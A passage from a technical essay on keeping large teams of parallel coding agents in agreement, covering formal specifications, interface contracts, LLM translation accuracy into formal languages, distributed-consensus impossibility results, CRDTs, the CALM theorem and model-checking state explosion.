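The pairwise rules don't satisfy this formula, because a temporal formula must hold in every possible run of the model, and a three-to-one majority loses in one run out of eight. An engineer could accept a weaker guarantee, such as "the majority wins with probability at least ⅞", or change the rules.

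The specification could also require F G all-A from every starting state. If the customer can only read A, this is the formula to use, because the majority matters only when the agents' first choices contain information about which format is better. The pairwise rules can't satisfy this formula either. If every agent starts with B, no meeting changes anything, so the agents would need some other way to learn that they should use A.

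### Contracts between agents

These formulas describe the whole team, so an agent writing one file can't tell from them what it has to do. An interface contract states what an agent may rely on and what it must guarantee in return. Chacón Sartori traces the idea to the computer scientists David Parnas and Bertrand Meyer. Parnas argued in 1972 that people can develop modules separately only if the interfaces between them are precise. Meyer's Design by Contract then expressed interfaces as conditions that must hold before and after an operation, together with invariants.

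Contracts for the format example might look like this:

| Agent | May rely on | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | At least one proposal arrives | It records either A or B and never changes the record |
| Writer | The record exists and never changes | Every file it writes is in the recorded format |
| Reader | Every file is in the recorded format | Its totals include the data in every file |

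The registrar's guarantee provides what the writers rely on, and the writers' guarantees together provide what the reader relies on. If every agent keeps its contract, no mixed product can result, however many writers there are. A new writer only has to meet its contract. Without contracts, any of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand agents might clash.

Contracts also help locate faults. If a file in format B turns up in a project whose record specifies A, the agent that wrote it broke its contract. If the record changed halfway through, the registrar is at fault.

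The guarantees must not depend on each other in a circle. If two agents each promise to adopt whatever format the other has chosen, both can keep their promises without ever choosing one, and the team is stuck. In the table, the registrar breaks the circle because it can act before any writer does, but then everything depends on the registrar.

Chacón Sartori concludes that contracts for code agents need to specify data structures as well as behaviour. The scores suggest also including a worked example, such as one complete sample file for a file format.

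### The right formula for the wrong wish

A proof can show that a system satisfies a formula, but someone still has to judge whether the formula captures the intended behavior. Suppose an engineer defines agreement on a format as "no agent holds A while another holds B". If all the agents start undecided and never choose a format, they still satisfy this formula, and a model checker would report success.

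*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a subtler case. Researchers gave a language model trained to write formal mathematics a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

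Such errors matter more as people hand the translation to language models. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies and call specification the bottleneck. They report that models get the syntax right more than 90% of the time, but the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.

The second pair of numbers comes from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o got 24.8% right, and the best model with extra training for the task, Gemma 2 27B, got 34.2%. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, so most of its mistakes would have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem. Many errors came from adding object types that the puzzles did not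 have. Dantas and colleagues give their own claim the lowest of four certainty ratings, and it is best read as a result about 2024 models on three toy domains.

Newer models have done far better on a related task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, mostly for video games and standard planning puzzles, and they were right 92–96% of the time. The task was easier, however, because an expert had already modelled each game and the models translated only the goals. Of the 90 goals, 45 were impossible to express, and a model counted as right if it reported this. Even so, each model wrote a formula for two to four of them.

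Results for temporal logic vary just as widely. GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements (44%) correctly in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), it translated only 8.3% correctly, mainly because it used names that did not match the ones supplied. Newcomb and Ochoa tested newer models on 15 requirements. GPT-5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%.

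Whole specifications are harder for language models to write than single formulas. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. All 26 of GPT-5's specifications had valid syntax, but only seven passed the model checker.

Accuracy figures for one of these tasks don't carry over to the others. Models have clearly improved since 2024, and the newest ones covered here date from about the end of 2025. But a translator that is wrong once in six attempts still needs a reviewer, probably a human one. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models judging specifications for program verification missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

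If parallel agents each translate the English requirements for themselves, they could easily end up with several specifications. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to translate every requirement five times and compared the attempts in pairs. Only 37% to 67% of the pairs matched, though some of the formulas that differed may have had the same meaning. It is safer to translate once, review the result and give every agent the same formula.

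### When every agent misreads the same sentence

Agents can also converge on the same misreading of a correct specification. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 bug reports from open-source Python projects and ran each model five times on every report. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. For 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes were wrong. If every run had failed independently at the same rate, this would have happened for about three bugs.

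Some bugs are harder than others, which explains part of the difference. But the wrong fixes to a given bug also resembled each other. One bug report was about an astronomy library that converted certain data to another type without warning, and the right fix was to delete four lines. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept the conversion and added a warning that the conversion would change in future. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way and also failed all five times.

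Using a mixture of models would help with some of these errors, since sixteen of the bugs caused this kind of repeated failure in only one of the four models. But eight of the bugs were never fixed by any model, and for seven, at least three models submitted wrong fixes in all five runs. Better prompting made little difference. When Mehta told the agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%.

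These were separate runs of single agents, so they don't show how a team would behave if its members could talk. They do show that unanimity is weak evidence of being right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), an earlier study by Mehta, points the same way. It found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently across repeated runs on a hard question, and in 52 of them the answer was wrong. (Hard questions were those on which the models averaged below 40%, so a high error rate was to be expected.)

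In the format example, suppose the specification requires "the format in the customer's manual", and the manual's first page still shows the old format, B. A thousand agents read the first page and choose B. All three formulas hold, because the agents converge, they never deliver a mixed product, and the initial majority wins. But the customer can't open the files. Only a formula that names A, or a test with the customer's own software, would expose the error.

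kirancodes treats an agent that misreads the prompt as a faulty machine and recommends tests, static analysis (automatic checks of code that don't run it) and verification. An agent whose work fails such a check has to stop or reinterpret the prompt, and can no longer build on its mistake. But the check must come from someone who did not share the misreading. If another copy of the same model writes the test from the same manual, the test will probably require B.

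### Is a complete specification already the program?

The more choices a specification fixes, the more it resembles the program itself. If only a full program removes all ambiguity, as kirancodes concedes, then writing a completely unambiguous specification means writing the program, which leaves no work for the agents.

A specification only needs to fix the choices that more than one agent depends on, and only those choices count towards k in the formula for mismatches. It doesn't need to reduce Φ(P) to one program. Agents that must all write format A can produce it with different code. Similarly, "return the same items in ascending order" fully specifies sorting but leaves the method open.

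Chacón Sartori's data give this some support. With the fullest description, an automatic detector found conflicting data structures or similar clashes in 23 of the 51 pairs of halves. Yet 13 of those 23 pairs passed at least half their tests when combined, because agents can sometimes store data differently and still fit the same interface.

Specifying even the shared parts can take a lot of work. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a machine-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires. It has only about 8,700 lines of C, but the specification took experts years. Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines in about a week, so specifying everything they built is not feasible, but specifying the file formats and interfaces they shared might be.

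It is also hard to know in advance which choices are shared. An agent may treat storing grades in a list or a dictionary as its own choice, but the choice is shared if another agent writes functions that use the same grades. Cursor's planners did not foresee the three SQL packages. A specification for a large team therefore also needs a rule for unforeseen choices, covering who decides, how the other agents find out, and what happens if the deciding agent has stopped. Theorems about agreement between unreliable machines limit what any such rule can guarantee.

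## Choosing a way to coordinate that can guarantee agreement

A registrar that records one format for everybody settles the choice, provided it keeps running. If it crashes before recording anything, the agents wait forever. The agents could vote instead. Suppose three agents favour A, B and B, each sends its vote to the other two, and ties go to A. Waiting for all three votes puts liveness at risk, because an agent that crashes before voting leaves the others waiting forever. If each agent instead counts only its own vote and the first one to arrive, safety is at risk because they can pick different formats. For example, agent 1 may receive agent 2's vote first, see a tie and pick A, while agent 2 receives agent 3's vote first and picks B.

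*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if one agent may stop without warning, every deterministic protocol for choosing between two values has at least one run in which no agent ever decides. Decisions must be final, no two agents may decide differently, and both values must be possible outcomes. The theorem assumes that every message arrives exactly once and undamaged, but can take any length of time. The agents have no clocks and can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one.

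The theorem requires both values to be possible, so it doesn't cover the protocol "always choose A". For an engineer, that may well be the best protocol. If the specification names the format, the agents have nothing to vote on, so the theorem matters only for choices the specification leaves open.

### How a choice can stay open forever

Call a state open if the agents could still end on either format, and settled if only one outcome remains, even if no agent knows it yet. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. Line up five starting states of four agents:

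AAAA, AAAB, AABB, ABBB, BBBB.

Suppose all of them were settled, the first on A and the last on B. Then two neighbouring states must be settled on different formats, say AAAB on A and AABB on B. These differ only in agent 3's vote. If agent 3 crashes before sending anything, the other three have identical information in both cases and must decide the same way, so the two states can't be settled on different formats.

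The next step is to show that, from an open state, there is always a way to deliver any waiting message and leave the choice open. Suppose instead that delivering message m to agent p always settled the choice. Then at some point, delivering m immediately would settle it on A, but delivering m after one other step would settle it on B. If a different agent takes that step, the order makes no difference, so the same state would be settled on both A and B, which is impossible. If p takes it, suppose p stops responding just beforehand. The other agents must be able to decide without p, because it may have crashed. But p may only be slow and could still take either path, so their decision would contradict one of the two outcomes.

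Repeating this step, with the agents taking turns to receive their oldest messages, produces a run in which every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but none ever decides. The requirement to tolerate a crash makes such a run possible, even though no agent crashes in it.

The Harvard lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* describe a more concrete danger, in which one agent receives the message that settles the choice and immediately crashes. The others can't find out which message it received, or even whether it has crashed.

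The first half of the proof also matters for predictability, and it holds even when delays are bounded. If a team must be able to keep working after losing any one member, a single crash can change the winner for some starting votes. An engineer can still require that a unanimous vote wins, but can't make the starting votes alone determine every outcome.

Fischer and colleagues didn't think they had shown that agreement is impossible in practice. They gave a deterministic protocol that always reaches agreement if a majority of the agents are running at the start and no agent crashes later. Agents that never start are therefore much less of a problem than agents that stop halfway. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* adds that the chance of the agents never deciding can be made arbitrarily small. That may be enough for the person running the team, but it is weaker than a guarantee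 of agreement in every run.

### Agents that contradict themselves

A crashed agent is at least silent. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including telling one colleague A and another B. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), proved that with unsigned messages, the honest agents can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the team. With n agents, f of them faulty, the condition is

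n ≥ 3f + 1.

A team of 4 can therefore tolerate one faulty agent, a team of 10 can tolerate three, and a team of 100 can tolerate 33.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three agents can't cope with even one traitor. In the format example, suppose the lead tells writer 1 to use A, and writer 2 reports that the lead said B. Writer 1 can't tell whether the lead or writer 2 is lying, so it has to use A in case the lead is honest. But if the lead sent the two writers different orders, writer 2 reasons the same way and uses B, so the writers disagree.

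### Ways round the theorem

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways to get around the 1985 theorem: randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors, and stronger synchronisation tools, such as a database that accepts only the first write to a record.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) relies on an assumption about timing. In one version of its model, messages arrive within a known time limit, but only after some unknown moment. Before then, they may be late or lost. The protocols never let two honest agents decide differently, however long this disruption lasts, and they reach a decision once the limit has held for long enough.

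If a protocol is correct in every run where the network eventually behaves well, then agents can't disagree in any run, so safety holds even in the bad period. Any disagreement would happen at a definite moment, and the network could start behaving well just after it. The protocol would then have failed in a run where it is assumed to be correct.

The price is that fewer agents may fail. If half the team could decide alone, two halves that lost contact could choose different formats. Dwork and colleagues worked out the exact limits, which give these numbers:

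| Type of fault | If the delay limit always holds | If it holds only eventually | Faults tolerated among 4, 10 and 100 agents, if it holds only eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any number | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 1, 4, 49 |
| Byzantine, signed messages | Any number | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 1, 3, 33 |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 1, 3, 33 |

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes agreement protocols that do not rely on timing. Instead, each agent has a failure detector, a component that lists the other agents it suspects of having crashed. The lists can be wrong repeatedly, but the agents can still reach agreement if a majority of them keep working and the lists eventually meet two conditions. From some point on, every crashed agent must stay on at least one working agent's list, and at least one working agent must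 be on no working agent's list.

In a simple detector, every agent regularly sends an "I'm alive" message. If another agent waits too long for one, it adds the sender to its list of suspected failures. If the message then arrives late, it removes the sender from the list and allows more time in future. A detector that keeps making mistakes may prevent the agents from reaching a decision, but it can't cause them to reach different decisions.

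Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, used coin flips instead. Each round has two exchanges, and in each of them an agent waits for n − f messages, because the other f may never come:

1. Every agent sends its current format to all. An agent that receives the same format in more than n/2 messages proposes it.
2. Every agent sends its proposal, or a blank. An agent that receives more than f proposals for a format decides on it. An agent that receives fewer, but at least one, adopts that format for the next round. An agent that receives none flips a coin between A and B.

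Two formats can't both be proposed in one round, since each would need more than half the votes. If one agent receives more than f proposals, every other agent receives at least one, because each agent misses at most f messages. So they all start the next round with the same format and decide on it.

If four agents, one of which may crash, are split two–two, none of them can receive three matching votes, so all four flip coins. The coins all match one time in eight, and otherwise the agents go on to another round. Ben-Or proves that the agents agree with probability one as long as fewer than half of them crash, even if an adversary who knows everything controls the order of the messages.

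This could take a very long time, since a hundred coins all match only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. The expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with n, but it stays constant if the agents run in step and the number of faults is at most on the order of √n. Random votes usually give one format a lead of about that size, so a few missing messages don't hide it. The Byzantine version needs n > 5f, which allows 19 faulty agents in a hundred.

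### Do these limits bind coding agents?

kirancodes wrote about these theorems in reply to colleagues who thought the best solution to coordination was to wait a few months for better models. The reply is that the assumptions fit coding agents well. An agent reads a message only when it finishes its current reasoning or its current tool call, and nobody can put a limit on how long that takes. It can also stop without warning, for instance by starting a script that never ends or by killing its own process. So no team, however intelligent, can guarantee both software that meets the specification and agreement on the final version. An agent that misreads the prompt counts as Byzantine, which limits how many misreadings a team can survive. (The post gives this limit as n > 3f + 1, which is slightly too strict.)

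The main point is right, since neither proof depends on how cleverly the agents choose their messages. But the conclusion also depends on the proofs' other assumptions, and people who build agent teams can change several of them.

One assumption of the 1985 theorem is that agents are deterministic. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but their randomness won't necessarily produce agreement. Ben-Or's proof needs coins that can land either way for every agent, and two agents with fixed opposite habits might never match. The groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested failed in most of their runs, usually by running out of time. It would be safer to have the harness flip the coins, which takes a few lines of code. The agents would then be guaranteed to agree with probability one, but not by any set deadline.

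The Byzantine limit raises a different problem, because it applies to the number of faulty agents regardless of why they fail. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of misreading the prompt. If they err independently, adding agents makes the limit much easier to stay within. The chance that more than 3 out of 10 misread the prompt is about 1.3%, and the chance that more than 33 out of 100 do is less than one in a billion. If the agents are copies of one model that all misread it together, the chance of exceeding the limit is 10% for a team of any size.

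Treating every misreading as Byzantine is too pessimistic. The impossible case with three agents depends on one agent telling the others different things. An agent that honestly believes the customer wants B will tell them all B. If the harness shows every vote to every agent and all the votes arrive, the agents will all reach the same result, however many have misread the prompt. The result is right if fewer than half have misread it. kirancodes admits that the Byzantine model is conservative, and that voting is unlikely to work well for whole programs because there are too many possible programs to vote on. Voting works better for a choice between two file formats.

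If a supervisor, which can be one ordinary program, records the first proposal and rejects the rest, two formats can never both win. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the scheme fails if the supervisor crashes. But most teams already depend on a harness that stops everything when it crashes, so the extra risk is small. kirancodes objects that a supervisor merging code into a shared repository only hard-codes one way of handling conflicts, and that some agents' work is still lost. Losing work is a real problem, as Cursor's merge conflicts show, but it is different from being unable to agree.

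Time-outs also help a lot, because a harness can kill an agent that has been silent for too long. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, that forced wrongly suspected processes to crash, so that every suspicion became correct. Killing an agent and starting a new one usually takes few resources. But Dwork and colleagues warn that if the time limit is too short, all the processes may soon count as faulty.

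The most useful part of kirancodes's argument may be that a test that catches a misreading and stops the agent turns a Byzantine failure into a crash. By the table above, a team of 100 can tolerate 49 crashed agents but only 33 Byzantine ones. The other agents still have to notice that the agent has stopped, and kirancodes suggests letting them use ps, a command that lists running processes, as a failure detector. But ps would miss an agent that is stuck in an endless tool call or is no longer working on the task, because its process is still running. A detector that checked for finished work would be better.

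The theorems show that any guarantee of agreement in an agent team depends on some condition, such as a time limit, a working majority, fair coin flips or a supervisor that keeps running. Teams can still agree, and ordinary software can often meet these conditions, but better models won't remove the need for them.

### Merging without a vote

All these protocols make agents wait for each other, which is sometimes unnecessary. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code agents that each created a database change and numbered it 267. The second file silently overwrote the first. The agents needed a way to keep both changes rather than choose between them.

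Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) can guarantee agreement. Each agent has its own copy of the data and updates it without consulting the others. Concurrent updates, which are made without knowledge of each other, are designed to commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order.

A shared set of proposed formats shows how this works. Each addition gets a unique label, and a removal cancels only the labels that the removing agent has seen. A format is in the set as long as it has at least one label left. Suppose the set contains A with label 1. One agent removes A. At the same time, a second agent adds A again with label 2, and a third adds B with label 3. Two copies receive these updates in different orders:

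| Step | Copy one receives | Copy one contains | Copy two receives | Copy two contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A (1) | | A (1) |
| 1 | Remove A (1) | Nothing | Add B (3) | A (1), B (3) |
| 2 | Add A (2) | A (2) | Add A (2) | A (1, 2), B (3) |
| 3 | Add B (3) | A (2), B (3) | Remove A (1) | A (2), B (3) |

Both copies end up the same. The removal doesn't cancel label 2, because the agent that removed A had never seen it.

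Gomes, Kleppmann and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove this for every possible order of messages. Their main theorem is that two copies that have received the same updates are identical if concurrent updates commute and each copy applies an update only after the updates its sender already knew about. Because the theorem compares copies two at a time, it holds for any number of agents. They applied it to this kind of set, to a counter, and to a list type suited to text editing. The proof for the set took about four hours and was done by someone who had never used a proof assistant before the project.

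The result is a safety property. The model allows messages to be lost, so the proof doesn't guarantee that all copies ever receive the same updates.

Such proofs have failed before. Gomes and colleagues list five published algorithms for merging edits that were claimed to have a key property, until counterexamples showed that they didn't. Two of the five had machine-checked proofs, which failed because they made false assumptions. Gomes and colleagues therefore modelled the network explicitly and derived everything from six standard assumptions about it.

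In the worked example, the agents agree about the set, but the set contains both formats. They could add a rule, such as "use the alphabetically first format that anyone has proposed", and never remove proposals. Once every proposal has reached every agent, they all hold the same format and keep it. This satisfies the convergence formula F G (all-A or all-B) for any number of agents, without coin flips or time limits. The outcome is also predictable, because the agents settle on A whenever any of them shares a proposal for A.

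The rule doesn't contradict the 1985 theorem, because the theorem is about final decisions and no decision under this rule is final. An agent that has seen only B can't know whether a proposal for A is on its way. If it starts writing files in B, it may have to convert them later, and the harness may already have accepted some. So the rule guarantees that the agents converge, but the finished product may still contain both formats.

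### Which tasks need no coordination

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain where the boundary lies. The CALM theorem, which Ameloot and colleagues proved, states that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program P is monotonic if more input never makes it take back an output:

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

Their two main examples are similar, but only the second requires coordination. To detect a deadlock, machines search for a cycle of processes that are waiting for each other. Later information can't remove such a cycle, so a machine can report the deadlock as soon as it finds one. To free unused memory, machines search for objects that nothing refers to. A single late message can reveal a reference to an object that seemed unused, so a machine must hear from all the others before freeing it.

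The same distinction applies to agents. An agent can safely announce "some agent has found a failing test" immediately, but not "no agent is still writing in format B", because another agent might be about to report that it is. Monotonic programs also don't need a list of who is in the network, which makes them attractive for teams that add agents during a run.

A task that isn't monotonic can sometimes be redesigned to be monotonic. In an online shopping cart, adding items is monotonic but deleting them isn't, so a common fix is to record deletions in a second set that also only grows. The checkout message may still reach a server before some of the changes do. To handle this, the message can list every change that came before it, so that each server can wait until it has them all. An agent team could do the same by attaching to each release a list of the changes it must contain.

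Choosing a format is hard to handle this way. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the original result, which was proved only for a restricted class of database programs, to any system describable by its permitted inputs and outputs. In this framework, choosing between two candidates is a commitment and therefore needs coordination, because it rules out an outcome that none of the remaining possible outcomes includes.

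One of Hellerstein's examples is an election with three voters who can't change their votes. Announcing a winner once two votes match needs no coordination, because the third vote can't change the result. But if the first two votes are A and B and the third voter has crashed, the others can either wait forever or commit to closing the polls. The three agents at the start had the same problem, and better merging can't remove it.

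### Six hundred runs of CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested merging without locks on real coding agents. One agent wrote the outline of a small web application with gaps marked "TODO", and up to five others filled the gaps in a shared CRDT document. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times in parallel mode and 50 times in sequential mode, for 600 runs in total.

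Every copy of the document converged in every run, as the theory predicts. The effect on speed varied widely:

| Task | In sequence (seconds) | In parallel (seconds) | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29.1% | +98% |
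| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39.4% | +189% |

On average, the parallel runs took 13.1% longer. The three slower tasks were also those where the parallel agents wrote far more code. Pugachev notes that the parallel agents were faster per character on five of the six tasks and concludes that the volume of code, not coordination, caused the slowdowns. But total time matters more to the user than speed per character, and some of the extra code may exist because the agents weren't coordinating. The experiment can't separate the effect of volume from that of coordination. It also didn't compare CRDTs with locks or any other method.

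A CRDT guarantees that all agents end up with the same document, but text that merges cleanly can still be wrong. Two agents may declare the same variable, as happened in these runs, or one may pass a number where the other expects text. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand and puts the rate of such conflicts at 5–10%. But the same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, and no mix of those could average 5–10%, so the true rate is unclear.

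The method for claiming tasks shows how a proof can depend on a hidden timing assumption. To claim a TODO, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and looks again. If its name is still there, it starts work. Pugachev sketches a proof that at most one agent can win each TODO, assuming the copies have converged by the time the agent looks again. But half of all updates take longer than about 50 milliseconds to spread, and 5% take longer than 200.

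Suppose agent 1 claims a task at time 0, agent 2 claims it 10 milliseconds later, and each update takes 150 milliseconds to arrive. If each agent waits 50 milliseconds after its claim before checking who has the task, each sees its own name and starts work. The copies agree on a single winner only afterwards. Elsewhere Pugachev reports synchronisation in under 10 milliseconds, which would make the 50-millisecond wait long enough, but a proof has to cover the slowest message.

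CALM predicts this problem, because claiming a task is a choice between candidates. When agents claim the same TODO, they duplicate some work, but if they used the same method to choose a format, they could deliver a product that mixes formats. This would be easy to fix here because all the updates already pass through one central server, which could grant each task to the first agent that asks for it.

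The registrar does the same job for the file format. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that a value set once and never changed is monotonic, because it only goes from unknown to known. Once the registrar has committed to a format, the writers don't need to coordinate about it again.

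## Checking a fixed number of agents and the explosion of joint states

For a fixed number of agents, a computer can check a coordination scheme without anyone writing a proof. A registrar is almost too simple to need this, so this example uses the pairwise format rules. Agent 1 starts with A and agents 2 and 3 start with B, a state we write as ABB.

### Checking three agents

A model checker needs a starting state, the rules and a formula. It applies every possible meeting to ABB and notes each state it hasn't seen before. Then it does the same with the new states, and carries on until a round produces nothing new:

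| Round | New states |
|---|---|
| Start | ABB |
| 1 | UBB, AUB, ABU |
| 2 | BBB, UUB, AAB, AUU, UBU, ABA |
| 3 | BUB, UAB, AAU, AUA, BBU, UBA |
| 4 | AAA, BAB, UAU, BBA, UUA |
| 5 | BAU, UAA, BUA |
| 6 | BAA, BUU |
| 7 | None |

The list contains 26 of the 27 combinations. Only UUU is missing, which confirms for three agents that somebody always holds a format.

To check a safety formula, the computer looks for a state that breaks it. Suppose the majority must win, so that from ABB the agents must never all hold A. AAA turns up in round 4, so the formula fails. The checker then traces the route back to the start and prints it as a counterexample:

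| Meeting | Who meets whom | Agents 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B B |
| 1 | 1 meets 2 | A U B |
| 2 | 1 meets 3 | A U U |
| 3 | 1 meets 2 | A A U |
| 4 | 1 meets 3 | A A A |

The search goes round by round, so no shorter counterexample exists. In the first two meetings, one agent holding A made two agents give up B and kept A itself. No agent held B after meeting 2, so B could no longer win, and all the agents held A after meeting 4.

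One possible repair is to make both agents lose their commitment when a committed A meets a committed B, as in the four-state rules that De Nicola and colleagues also checked. The two sides' committed agents then cancel one for one until only the majority has any left.

Real tools produce similar counterexamples. In *Modelling and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Sequential Emulation*, Di Stefano (2020) checked a classic puzzle in which five philosophers share five forks and each needs two to eat. The tool printed a ten-step counterexample in which every philosopher picks up one fork and then waits for a neighbour's. Agents that each hold one file lock and wait for another can get stuck in the same way.

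### What counts as a fair schedule

Agreement is a liveness property, F G (all-A or all-B), so no single state can violate it. The checker instead looks for a loop that the agents can enter and repeat forever without agreeing. With an unrestricted schedule, it immediately finds one in which agents 2 and 3 keep meeting without changing state and agent 1 never takes part.

An engineer might rule this out by making the agents take turns, which is what the "fair" option in Di Stefano's tool does. A stricter rule would make every agent meet every other, in both roles, again and again. The format rules fail even then:

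| Meeting | Who meets whom | Agents 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B B |
| 1 | 1 meets 2 | A U B |
| 2 | 2 meets 1 | A U B |
| 3 | 3 meets 2 | A B B |
| 4 | 1 meets 3 | A B U |
| 5 | 3 meets 1 | A B U |
| 6 | 2 meets 3 | A B B |

Every ordered pair has met exactly once, and the agents have returned to their initial states. A harness that repeated this schedule would keep them disagreeing forever.

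The check passes under the stronger fairness that De Nicola and colleagues define, in which anything that remains reachable eventually happens. Each of the other 24 states has a route to AAA or BBB, and no meeting leads out of those two, so every fair run eventually reaches agreement. Random pairing is fair in this sense with probability one, but a fixed rota may not be. Anyone relying on this guarantee therefore needs to know how the harness schedules the agents.

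### Three to the power of n

If each agent has three possible states, each added agent triples the number of joint states, which are the combinations of all the agents' individual states. Ten agents have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and a hundred have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In general, n agents with m states each have mⁿ joint states, and anything they share multiplies that total by the number of states it can be in. For example, if the ten agents share ten files, and each file is missing, in format A or in format B, the total is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

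Faster computers help very little, because each new agent multiplies the work. The table gives the largest team that fits within a billion joint states, and within a trillion:

| States per agent | Agents within a billion | Agents within a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 |

De Nicola and colleagues measured this growth on a model of flocking birds that must settle on a common direction. Their check covered every starting position and direction on a 10-by-10 grid, and every order of events up to a set number of steps. Confirming agreement took 153 seconds for three birds, 29 minutes for four and over 15 hours for five. Larger flocks also took longer to agree, so the step limit had to rise from 12 to 19 and then 27. Adding the fifth bird multiplied the checking time by 32, and if a sixth did the same, the check would take about three weeks.

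### Counting agents instead of naming them

The format rules treat all agents alike, so ABB, BAB and BBA differ only in the numbering. A checker can exploit this symmetry by recording only how many agents hold A, B and U. This is the counter representation. It has

(n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

configurations, the number of ways to split n identical agents into three groups.

| Agents | Joint states | Configurations |
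|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,151 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | 501,501 |

A laptop can search half a million configurations, so an exact check of a thousand format agents is feasible. But the counts don't record who met whom, so they can't represent the six-meeting rota above. They also can't express a formula about one particular agent, such as "agent 1 always keeps its format".

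The saving depends on agents having few states. A thousand agents with ten states each have about 3 × 10²¹ configurations, far too many to list.

Distinct roles weaken the symmetry, because a planner and a worker aren't interchangeable. *No big deal* (2012) groups agents by role and shows that the model doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents if the number of roles is fixed. Ten planners and 90 workers, each with three states, have 66 × 4,186 = 276,276 configurations. But 50 roles with two agents each have 6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁸. If all 100 agents have different roles, the total is back to 3¹⁰⁰.

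Memory increases the number of joint states even more. Suppose each of 100 agents also remembers the last ten proposals it read, each of them A or B. An agent then has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible states. Counting only how many agents are in each state reduces the total from about 5 × 10³⁴⁸ to about 3 × 10¹⁹¹, which is still far too many to enumerate.

Language-model agents have much longer histories than that, and two agents in a team rarely have the same one. A formal model can leave the histories out, but then somebody has to show that they don't affect the result.

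### Other ways to shrink the search

Partial-order reduction avoids checking every order of steps that don't affect each other. If ten agents each save their own file, the order doesn't change the result. An ordinary checker still visits all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of saved and unsaved files, while partial-order reduction can follow a single order and visit 11 states. CRDTs suit this method well because their concurrent updates commute.

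The reduction helps little when many agents change the same thing, such as the Cursor file that 1,173 agents touched. It also has to keep different orders of actions if the formula depends on them, for instance if agent 3 must never save before agent 2.

Symbolic model checking stores a description of a set of states instead of listing each one. The description "at least one agent has a format" covers 26 states for three agents and 3¹⁰⁰ − 1 for a hundred, but its length stays the same. *ATL\*AS* (2025) compares the two approaches on a benchmark built around a counter. The checker that listed states took over 27 hours to handle nearly 500,000, while the symbolic checker handled more than three million in under an hour and a half.

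In the format example, a checker that could handle six times as many states could handle fewer than two extra agents. But how far a symbolic checker can go depends on whether the sets of states have short descriptions, so the number of states is a poor guide. If each agent's format depends on a complicated history of meetings, the description of a set may be almost as long as a list of its states.

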